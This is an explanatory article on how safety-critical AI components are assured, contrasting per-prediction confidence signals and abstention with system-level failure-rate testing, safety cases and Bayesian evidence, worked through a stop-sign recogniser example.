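# Per-prediction trust signals and system-level assurance in safety-critical AI

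## Two kinds of evidence that an AI output can be trusted

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft's controls or a medical device, is one whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property. Engineers now build such systems with components that learned their task from data, such as a program that reads road signs from camera images. These components make mistakes fairly often. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that perception systems of this sort "will never be perfect" and that the design around them has to allow for their mistakes.

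Two kinds of evidence bear on whether to trust an AI component. Per-prediction signals come with each output while the system runs. The component may attach a confidence score to its answer or withhold the answer, and a monitor may raise an out-of-distribution flag, a warning that the input appears to come from outside the data the model was built on. System-level evidence is a claim about how the system behaves over all its uses, for instance that it fails on fewer than 2 in 1,000 inputs of a certain type.

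*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced a popular method for explaining the outputs of machine learning models, distinguished between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (2019) gave a reason for this distinction: a model with a low average error can still make large errors on some types of input.

### A recogniser that must not miss stop signs

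*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through the example of a car that has to stop at every intersection with a stop sign. One of the car's components reports whether a camera image contains a stop sign.

The failure that matters for this component is an undetected failure, in which the image contains a stop sign, the recogniser reports that there is none, and nothing marks the report as doubtful. A missed sign that comes with a warning does not count, because the car can still respond to the warning. Even an undetected failure need not cause an accident, since the car may have other sources of information.

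The target in the example is a probability of undetected failure below 0.002, at a confidence level of 0.9999. The recogniser is tested on 100,000 images that each contain a stop sign, and it passes if it misses fewer than 149. Every miss counts as an undetected failure because the recogniser raises no warnings in this simplest version. A failure rate of exactly 0.002 would produce about 200 misses, but the limit is stricter because a recogniser with that failure rate could miss fewer than 200 by chance. The confidence level is how often a procedure like this one gives a bound that holds. It is unrelated to a confidence score, which applies to a single image.

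The result applies only within the operating domain, meaning the conditions the system is meant for and was tested in. Here the domain is public streets in Germany. If the car crosses into France, Kläs and colleagues assume every output is a failure, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the domain. The European aviation regulator, EASA, draws the same boundary in a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, asking for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

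### What a score of 98% claims

Suppose the recogniser reports "no stop sign" with a confidence score of 98%. It is hard to find a fact about this image that would make the number right, because the image either contains a stop sign or does not. Running the recogniser repeatedly on the same image would not produce a 98% success rate either. Kläs and colleagues point out that software in the same state gives the same output for the same input, so a thousand runs would all be correct or all be wrong.

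*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates the general point with rain. In one world, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In another, God picked the rainy days at random before the start of time, so the chance of rain is 100% on those days and 0% on the rest. A forecaster could not work out which world they lived in from any number of weather records. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) draws the same conclusion about risk predictions for patients and borrowers, where outcomes alone cannot establish even whether the true individual probabilities are all zeros and ones.

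What an engineer can do is count. Collect the outputs that carried a score of 98%, find out which were right, and see whether the share is 98%. This agreement is calibration. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain it with a forecaster: on the days with a forecast of 60% rain, it rains 60% of the time, and likewise for every other value the forecaster uses. For a recogniser the condition is

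P(output is correct | score = *v*) = *v*, for every score *v*.

"98% likely to be right" can be tested only as a claim about a group of outputs, and the percentage depends on which group is used. Suppose a system processes 10,000 images, 1,000 of them foggy, and gets 200 wrong. A crude scoring method gives every output 98%. A finer method gives the clear images 99% and the foggy ones 89%, which matches the 90 errors among the 9,000 clear images and the 110 among the foggy ones. Both methods are perfectly calibrated, but the same foggy image gets 98% from one and 89% from the other. Gopalan and Hu note that such scores don't contradict each other, because the two methods average over different groups.

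The image is foggy, but the camera also took it at dusk, on a country road, through a dirty lens. Each of those groups has its own error rate, so the rate we assign to the image depends on which group we choose. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narrowing the group until it fits the image exactly doesn't solve this, because too few examples would remain to estimate an error rate. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, a paper on the fairness of risk scores, Lily Hu (2024) shows that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, since any other predictor is miscalibrated on the group made up of all its errors.

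Some calibrated scores are better than others. *On Individual Risk* (2014) distinguishes two directions of reasoning. The first goes from the group to the individual, so a foggy image is given the frequency observed among foggy images. In the second, a model assigns a probability to each case, and averages over groups test the model. Roth and colleagues build on the second. If two models' predictions differ substantially on many cases, those differences can be used to identify a large group on which their average predictions differ, and counting outcomes in that group refutes at least one of the models. In the fog example, the two methods differ on the foggy images, where 890 of 1,000 outputs are right, which refutes the crude method's 98%. Its owners can correct it and repeat the comparison until the models' predictions agree almost everywhere. This agreement still does not measure the true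 probability for a single image, and the predictions may still differ on a few images.

The choice of group matters for safety. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 road images contain a stop sign, and the recogniser finds 901 of the signs. On the other 99,099 images it reports "no stop sign" with a score of 99.9%. It is right on 99,000 of them, or 99.9%, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Yet the recogniser has missed 99 of the 1,000 stop signs, about fifty times as many as the target allows. The score concerns the share of "no stop sign" reports that are right, while the target limits the share of stop signs that the recogniser misses. A signal becomes evidence that the target is met only after someone has measured how it behaves on the population the target covers.

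### Averages, groups and future images

A guarantee is marginal when it holds on average over a population of cases, and conditional when it holds for a given input, class or group. In the fog example, the 98% figure is marginal and the 89% figure is conditional on fog. A manufacturer interested in the total number of errors across a large fleet may be content with the marginal figure, but people who live in a foggy valley have reason to want the conditional one.

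*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the same gap for conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the true one. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average across inputs, so the sets can consistently include the true answer less often than promised in one subgroup and more often in another. Enough data makes guarantees for groups possible, but an informative guarantee for each input is generally impossible without further assumptions.

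Even a marginal figure carries over from past images to future ones only under an assumption, usually exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this informally as the idea that a sequence is equally likely to appear in any order. Swapping calibration images with future ones would therefore not change the sequence's probability. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though those draws are not independent of each other. Summer calibration images followed by images from winter driving are not exchangeable, because snow would show which images came later.

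The winter is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or outcomes in use and those in the calibration and test data. The car in the snow is still in Germany, so a shift can happen well inside the operating domain. A shift can also spread through the domain gradually, as when the authorities redesign the sign or new kinds of building appear behind it. The National Academies illustrate the problem with photographs of stop signs in harsh conditions, which a recogniser trained on ordinary photographs would have difficulty reading.

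### A low failure rate with a useless signal, and the reverse

A failure rate can show that a component will miss about 1 stop sign in 1,000, but not which one. A per-prediction trust signal is meant to identify the bad output, and how well it does so is largely independent of how often the component fails.

A component that uses a trust signal for abstention withholds an output when the score is too low and hands the case to a fallback or a person. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the standard definitions. A selection function accepts or rejects each input. The acceptance rate, called coverage in the selective prediction literature, is the share of inputs it accepts, and the selective risk is the error rate among the accepted outputs. The aim is to lower the risk without rejecting too many inputs.

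Consider two imaginary recognisers, each tested on 100,000 images with a stop sign. To pass, a recogniser must have fewer than 149 undetected failures.

| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Signs missed | 100 | 5,000 |
| Images flagged | 0 | 6,000 |
| Missed signs among the flagged images | 0 | 4,500 |
| Undetected failures | 100 (0.1%) | 500 (0.5%) |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 94% |
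| Selective risk | 0.1% | 0.53% |
| Result | passes | fails |

Recogniser A passes although its signal cannot distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. It gives every output a score of 99.9%, so any threshold flags either all the images or none. The scores are even perfectly calibrated on this test, because 99.9% of the outputs are right. Gopalan and Hu make the same observation about a forecaster who predicts the long-run average every day.

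Most engineers would welcome Recogniser B's signal, which flags 6% of the images and catches nine in ten misses. But B misses 5,000 signs, so 500 misses still go uncaught, which is more than three times the limit.

B's selective risk and rate of undetected failure are close because it accepts most images. The two differ widely when a component abstains often. If B accepted only 10,000 of the images and got 50 of those wrong, its selective risk would be 0.5%, about the same as before, but undetected failures would fall to 0.05% of all stop signs, well within the target. However, the car would have to rely on something else at nine out of ten stop signs. A low rate of undetected failure therefore means little without the acceptance rate.

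### Acting on an output and approving a system

The signal is meant to change what the system does next. The National Academies suggest that if a vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the vehicle should slow down and move closer, which may allow it to recognise the object. Calibration makes such choices easier to get right. Gopalan and Hu give an example in which carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. Carrying the umbrella is then the better choice whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%, and someone with only a calibrated forecast can apply that threshold as if the forecast were the true probability. By the same arithmetic, if missing a stop sign is 999 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, a car should slow down whenever the chance of an unseen sign is 1 in 1,000 or more.

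*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, 2023) presents a per-prediction trust signal for traffic-sign recognition. An "uncertainty wrapper" attaches an uncertainty estimate to the recogniser's output, and drawing on successive images improved the estimates. Such a signal can still be wrong. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a system that acts with high apparent confidence on a false picture of the world. A car that slows down only when its confidence score is low has no protection against this kind of failure.

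Before the first image arrives, someone has to make a separate decision about whether the car should be on the road at all. No score exists at that point, so the decision has to rest on system-level evidence. In established safety engineering, such evidence belongs in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence and explicit assumptions, that a system meets a stated claim. When the claim is about safety, it is called a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the standard definition ties each one to "a given application in a given operating environment".

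*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) gives a small example involving a component that detects cones. One claim in the safety argument rests on tests in which the component found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%. The method converts these counts into a degree of belief in the claim, then adds some uncertainty by hand because the test data may have flaws that don't show up in the counts.

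A signal can support the same kind of argument through its overall performance in testing, rather than its score on one image. Kläs and colleagues credit it with the share of missed stop signs that it flagged, using a conservative lower bound on that share at the same confidence level as the bound on the failure rate.

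## Setting the safety target and measuring the failure rate

Kläs and colleagues chose the stop-sign target of 0.002 for illustration. In a real project, engineers set the target by deciding how often the whole system may cause harm, tracing how it could do so, and dividing the permitted failures among the components.

### From an accident to a number

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, worked through most of this process for an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and power cables. They began with the mission's requirements, such as avoiding collisions and keeping a safe distance from the equipment. They then did a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry in which a team asks what would happen if each flow in a design were late, missing or wrong. For example,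 the robot's object detector might misclassify an object and send a wrong value to the path planner, which could lead to erratic navigation or a collision. One of the remedies they listed was a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects.

To work out that minimum, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that connects component failures to the accident through logic gates. An AND gate means that several things must go wrong together, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. Engineers can calculate the accident rate from the component failure rates, or start from a tolerable accident rate and adjust the component rates until the tree gives that result.

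As an invented example, suppose the car may run at most 1 stop sign in 100,000 and carries a map that is missing 1 sign in 200. The car runs a sign only if the recogniser misses it and the map lacks it. If the recogniser misses 2 signs in 1,000, the car runs 0.002 × 0.005 = 0.00001 of all signs, which just meets the target. But the multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent. Signs missing from the map are often new or temporary, and these may also be harder to recognise. If the recogniser missed 1 in 50 of them, the car would run 1 sign in 10,000, ten times the limit. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), two veterans of critical-software assurance, warn against assuming independence even when engineers have developed the two components separately.

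Bloomfield and Rushby call the tolerable accident rate at the top of the tree a social and political question about who bears the risk and who benefits. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and British practice requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For the underwater robot, the obvious comparison was with human divers and remote operators, but Dong and colleagues found that statistics on their performance were lacking. Koopman and Widen, writing about self-driving cars, argue that a favourable overall balance of risk is not enough, because a fleet could reduce total deaths while transferring risk to a vulnerable group such as pedestrians.

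Bloomfield and Rushby trace accidents of modern aircraft to flaws in the safety requirements, and say that none resulted from a failure to verify that the system met them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the requirements did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor.

The fault tree also determines which errors to count. Dong and colleagues give the example of traffic lights, where labelling a red light green is critical to safety and labelling a green light red only affects performance. On the stop-sign branch, testers should count undetected failures. If they counted every error, they could reject a recogniser for finding stop signs on billboards. If needless braking also turns out to be dangerous, it gets its own branch and target.

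### How rare is rare enough

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, an earlier report by Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), gives a rough scale. Weak assurance supports a failure rate of about 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000), modest assurance 10⁻⁶, and strong assurance 10⁻⁹. They suggest 10⁻¹² for systems that could threaten human existence, but describe all these figures as speculative.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from aviation. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects even one in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of a type. That lifetime is about 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of around 90 minutes each, so the limit is roughly one failure per billion hours.

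Cars have a much worse record. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads, and there are slightly more than 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. A target of one death per billion miles would therefore make self-driving cars about ten times safer than human drivers. At an average of 30 mph, this is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which Bloomfield and Rushby round to 10⁻⁷. They doubt that the public would accept this target. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said that even 320 a year from driverless cars would be a disaster. If the cars have to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, the target would be about as strict as the one for aircraft, or stricter.

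These rates are for whole vehicles, per hour or per mile, while the stop-sign target is for one component, per sign. That target can be much looser because a car encounters a limited number of stop signs in an hour, and because other parts of the car can prevent an accident after a missed sign.

### Counting misses

Suppose testers show the recogniser *n* images with a stop sign and it misses *k* of them. The measured rate *k*/*n* could be low by luck, so they calculate an upper bound. For a confidence level *CL*, this is the failure rate *p* at which *k* or fewer misses would have a probability of only 1 − *CL*:

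Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 1 − *CL*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of *n*. The recogniser passes if the bound is no higher than the target.

With no misses at all, the sum reduces to (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the number of tests needed is

*n* = ln(1 − *CL*) / ln(1 − *p*).

This gives about 4,600 images for the stop-sign target of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence, and about 3 billion for a target of 10⁻⁹ at 95%.

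Kläs and colleagues describe a test that uses 100,000 images and allows fewer than 149 misses. A test of 4,600 images with no misses allowed would protect the public equally well against a recogniser that is too unreliable, but the longer test reduces the developer's risk of having a good recogniser rejected. A recogniser with a true failure rate of 0.001, half the target rate, has only a 1% chance of getting through 4,600 images without a miss. On the longer test it would miss about 100 images and almost certainly pass.

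The testers have to fix the number of images and the limit on misses in advance. If they plan for 4,600 images, see one miss, and keep testing until the total looks acceptable, they give a bad recogniser a second chance to pass, and the confidence level falls below 99.99%.

### A certificate for one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a way to certify AI components to aviation standards. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the component must withstand. The developer then shows by sampling that the component stays within the limit. Their example is the vision system of an automatic emergency brake, with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹. They discuss how many samples such a target needs at 99% confidence.

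The developer starts with images that the network classifies correctly, such as photographs with a pedestrian, and adds random glare, scratches or sensor noise. For each altered copy, the method records the highest score that the network gives to any wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates from the curve how often a disturbance would cause an error. Finally, it averages the results over all the images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far this average could be from the true one:

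P(true rate − measured rate ≥ *t*) ≤ exp(−2*nt*²).

Even if the measured rate is zero, the margin *t* can be no larger than the target *p*, so the developer needs *n* = ln(1/(1 − *CL*)) / (2*p*²) images. Levy and Perl point out that the developer can calculate this number in advance, but they don't give it. For a target of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take a computer about 73,000 years to process at a million images per second. The zero-failure binomial formula gives 4.6 billion images, 500 million times fewer.

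The gap is wide because the binomial number grows with 1/*p* and the Hoeffding number with 1/*p*². Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, and this form of it does not account for how little rare failures vary from sample to sample. The table compares the two numbers at 95% confidence, assuming no failures occur.

| Target failure rate | Tests needed, binomial | Tests needed, Hoeffding |
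|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is conservative and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. A tighter inequality would help, but the framework has other problems when the target is this strict. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, and a few thousand samples can't show whether the distribution still fits that far out. In one comparison, the method estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94% when the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%. Errors of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points are small relative to a failure rate of 6%, but they are at least a million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

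The certificate also leaves out pedestrians that the network misses without any added disturbance, because the procedure starts from correctly classified images. The target is a rate per hour, but the method measures a rate per altered image, and a camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. Levy and Perl present the brake as a proof of concept and report no test results for it. They also warn that sampling may overlook a small region of inputs where the network fails badly, in which case the method would certify an unsafe system.

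Their risk budget is useful however strict the target is. It multiplies the failure rate under each condition by how often the condition occurs, and requires the sum to stay below the target. Suppose 1% of stop signs appear in strong glare. A recogniser that misses 10% of those and 0.1% of the others has an overall failure rate of 0.00199, just under 0.002. The budget shows how a low miss rate on the other signs offsets the high one in glare, and an authority that finds a 10% miss rate in glare unacceptable can set a separate limit for it.

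### What testing cannot reach

Three billion failure-free tests may be possible for a component that runs on stored images, if someone can collect and label the images. For a whole vehicle, each test is an hour of operation on the road or in the air. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a billion hours is about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. A 95% confidence level requires three times as many hours, all without failure.

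The same arithmetic applies to cars. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's fatal accident rate is no worse than 10 per billion miles, roughly the human rate, would require about 300 million miles of driving without a fatal accident. A thousand cars driving day and night at 30 mph could cover that distance in a little over a year. A target 100 times stricter would take them 114 years, and any software change during that time would raise the question of whether the earlier miles still counted.

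Aircraft nevertheless meet their target because engineers first examine the design and how it was built until they have good reason to believe it contains few or no faults. Testing then adds to that evidence.

### Starting from a belief

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier knowledge with test results. An assessor expresses the knowledge as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and updates it as results come in. But nobody can justify a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being "80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³". An assessor may have grounds for that claim, but not for saying how the probability is spread on either side of 10⁻³.

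Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of prior belief. It uses whichever prior fits that statement and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed this approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* for cases where an expert's claims might be wrong. The result is a degree of belief about one system, not a confidence level.

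Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of what such a belief adds. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. But if we were 95% sure beforehand that it had no faults, we can expect about 10*n* more hours without a failure.

The worst case can be worked out. With probability 0.95 the system never fails, and otherwise it has some unknown failure rate *x* per hour. After *n* hours without a failure, the probability of a further *m* hours without one is

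[0.95 + 0.05(1 − *x*)^(*n* + *m*)] / [0.95 + 0.05(1 − *x*)^*n*].

This probability falls only slightly if *x* is high, because the tests would probably have exposed the fault, or if *x* is very low, because the fault probably won't show up later. For *m* = 10*n*, the probability is lowest, at 96.4%, when the fault causes a failure about once every 4*n* hours. That leaves up to a 3.6% chance of failure over the next 10*n* hours. The result also depends heavily on the initial belief, which would have given 95% without any testing.

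That belief is hard to justify for a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand such a component's internal workings well enough, and a stop-sign recogniser almost certainly has faults. An assessor can instead start from a belief about the component's failure rate. Suppose she is 90% sure that the rate is below a tenth of the target *p* and wants to be 95% sure that it meets the target. Under the worst prior consistent with her belief, she needs about 0.83/*p* failure-free tests, compared with 3/*p* for the binomial test at 95%. This is 415 tests instead of about 1,500 for the target of 0.002, but still 830 million for a target of 10⁻⁹.

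*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount. This is true, but the amount becomes small only when the assessor's initial confidence is close to the level she needs to reach. An assessor who starts out 94% sure needs about 0.21/*p* tests to become 95% sure, and nearly all of her assurance comes from whatever made her 94% sure.

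The remaining doubt about a safety claim can contribute more to the estimated risk than the claimed failure probability does. Strigini (2025) considers a system with a claimed mishap probability of 10⁻⁷ per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the claim is wrong and the true probability is 10⁻², the overall probability is about 10⁻³, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where pre-operation assessments were badly wrong. Safe operation reduces this doubt, because a system with a mishap probability of 10⁻² is unlikely to complete many missions without a mishap.

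### Releasing a system in steps

If safe operation is evidence, a manufacturer can start with a small release and expand as the evidence builds. This is called bootstrapping. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains it for aircraft, where there may be only about 1,000 test flights before certification but 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights over the lifetime of the type. At the start, the regulator needs enough assurance only for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six.

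In Bloomfield and Rushby's version, the fleet operates for about 10⁵ hours in its first year, so the manufacturer needs 10⁴ hours of testing if the multiplier is ten. If the hours then grew tenfold every year, the fleet would pass a billion in the fifth year. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes managing the release of new types of system this way to keep the risk acceptable at each stage.

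Philip Koopman, the engineer who wrote with Widen about acceptable risk, objects to the practice. His talk *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) argues that testing a car's safety on the road with no driver on board is unsafe, and that bootstrapping doesn't fix this. During the first stage, people on the road are exposed to a system that the manufacturer hasn't yet shown to be safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified prior confidence, but objects when it rests only on tests and accumulated miles. They agree that early users face a higher estimated risk, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the first day and later experience only lowers the estimate. In his talk, however, Koopman includes "probably perfect" arguments among the schemes that he says will disappoint their users.

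The reply works for an aircraft control system if engineers have examined its design in detail. It is much weaker for a car that depends on a learned recogniser, because nobody knows how to do the examination that would justify the initial belief. Koopman's objection therefore stands unless the manufacturer can find other grounds for the belief, such as a simpler safety mechanism around the recogniser or a human driver who can take over.

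Bootstrapping also assumes that no failure occurs along the way. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how much evidence it takes to restore confidence after one. Their example is a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car's planned action is safe. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The assessor is initially 90% sure that the monitor fails on no more than about 1 in 10 billion decisions. After roughly 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, the monitor makes one error.

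If the log records only that a failure occurred, about 10¹⁰ further correct decisions restore the assessor's belief to 95%. If it also records the kind of failure, about 10¹³ are needed, because a good monitor might almost never make that kind of error, so a single example is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never makes it, no number of later correct decisions is enough. Merging the two kinds of failure into one count understates the evidence needed here by a factor of about 1,000, even though it looks cautious.

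### What a failure count takes for granted

These calculations all assume that the tests resemble real use. Dong and colleagues call the distribution of inputs in real use the operational profile, and they show its effect with an artificial problem in which a classifier sorts points in a square into two categories. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated the failure rate in each. The plain average was 0.30%, but weighting each cell by how often inputs fell there raised it to 0.49%, because inputs were most common near the boundary between the categories, where the classifier made most of its errors. For the stop-sign recogniser, the equivalent mistake would be testing mainly on clear daytime photographs. The test images must also be new to the recogniser, so developers can't use them for training or tuning.

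The binomial formula also assumes that the tests are independent. A car approaching a stop sign may take 50 images of it, and if a branch hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. So 100,000 images from 2,000 approaches provide far less evidence than 100,000 images of different signs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that when tests may be correlated and the assessor's initial confidence is too low, passing more tests can eventually reduce her confidence in the system. Salako and Muhammad obtained a similar result and explain that a very long run without failures may mean that conditions stayed easy throughout.

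Estimating a failure rate from past operation also assumes that future operation will be similar. A software update or a move to a new city can break this assumption. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines how much old evidence should count after such a move. In its numerical example, the assessor's confidence rises from 0.8 to 0.844 after 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 0.899, and further scenarios from there add little. Evidence from the new setting has more effect, and manufacturers can keep collecting it in service to update the estimated failure rate for each situation.

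Finally, someone has to know the right answer for every test, which can be difficult even with complete records. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, using a model that may be wrong.

For photographs, the answers come from human labellers, who also make mistakes. Kläs and colleagues note that images that are hard to label tend to be hard for the recogniser too. If a labeller overlooks a half-hidden stop sign and the recogniser misses it as well, the test records a correct answer. They therefore assume the worst, that every labelling error hides a failure:

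true failure rate ≤ failure rate measured on the test data + label error rate.

Suppose 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, a rate that developers can estimate by having several people label the same images. The measured failure rate must then be below 0.001 instead of 0.002. On 100,000 images, the recogniser must have fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. The limit falls by more than half because chance variation is proportionally larger when the expected count is smaller. Recogniser A, which passed the earlier test with 100 misses, would now fail.

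Adding more images of the same quality cannot remove this penalty. If 2 labels in 1,000 were wrong, the label errors alone would equal the whole target failure rate, and even a recogniser with no recorded misses would fail. For a target of 10⁻⁶, fewer than one image in a million could be mislabelled.

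## Choosing a per-prediction signal and a threshold for abstaining

A developer whose recogniser has too many undetected failures can train it to miss fewer signs, or add a signal that flags more of the misses. Flagging them requires a confidence score for each output and a threshold below which the recogniser abstains. Some scores come from the network's normal calculation, but others require running the network many times, which may be too slow for a moving car.

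### Scores from an image classifier

A classifier ends by calculating a number called a logit for each possible class. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ).

The confidence score is the largest softmax probability *p*, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. With logits of 4 for "no stop sign" and 0 for "stop sign", the score is 98.2%.

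The softmax score measures how strongly the network favours one class over the others, which can be a poor guide to how often such answers are right. Rabanser (2025) notes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that softmax scores tend to be too high on ambiguous, difficult or unrecognisable inputs. The scores for all classes have to add up to 1 even when the image shows nothing the network has learned.

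Long training makes the problem worse. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image classifier for 200 passes through its data and found that its scores were best calibrated after about 60. The remaining passes improved accuracy slightly but raised the scores of doubtful images until they nearly matched those of clear ones.

An ensemble replaces the single network with several. Developers train each one from a different random starting point, average the networks' class probabilities and use the largest average as the score. If three networks give "no stop sign" 99%, 95% and 40%, the ensemble's score is 78%. The score falls when the answer depends on randomness in training. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced the method for deep networks in 2017, and it remains one of the most effective. Five networks take five times as much computing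 as one, both in training and for every image afterwards.

Dropout sampling approximates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on during use and averaging the results of many runs, each of which uses a slightly different network. This avoids training several networks but still needs many runs per image. Rabanser's method saves copies of the network during training and rejects an input if the late copies disagree too much with the final network's answer.

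A monitor can also measure how familiar an image is. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, before calculating the logits, and similar images usually have similar features. The monitor compares the new image's features with those of its nearest neighbours in a reference set, or with the average for each class. This takes one run of the network plus the comparison. Many out-of-distribution flags work this way, although they can miss unfamiliar inputs. The network can also be wrong about a familiar image, such as when a recogniser misses a half-hidden sign on an ordinary street.

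### Scores from a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each token. Averaging these probabilities over a response gives a score without running the model again, but the average partly reflects how predictable the wording was. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) point out in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* that a long chain of reasoning contains many unimportant tokens that distort the average.

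Developers can instead prompt the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. This stated confidence requires no access to the model's internals, but it usually takes a second response. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that for most of its answers, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right on about 82% of them. Nearly all its confidence scores fell between 90% and 100%, which makes it hard to set a threshold that separates right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely and was close to calibrated when the evidence it was given was clean.

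*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared models by Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50% would score 0.25. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than several older models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the judgements of newer proprietary models fit their own stated confidence more closely, but this consistency doesn't show that the judgements are correct.

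To measure agreement, the developer asks the model the same question many times and counts how often the answers match. The answers can vary because language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so Kläs and colleagues' point that repeated runs are all right or all wrong does not apply here. A hundred samples take a hundred times as much computation as one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time still gets a high score.

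### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small model that predicts failure from the internal activity of a larger one. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At every step, the method averages the internal activity for each of two cameras and for the instruction, then joins the three averages into a list of 6,144 numbers. A small network with 6.6 million parameters reads these lists in sequence and outputs a failure score, taking less than a millisecond per step.

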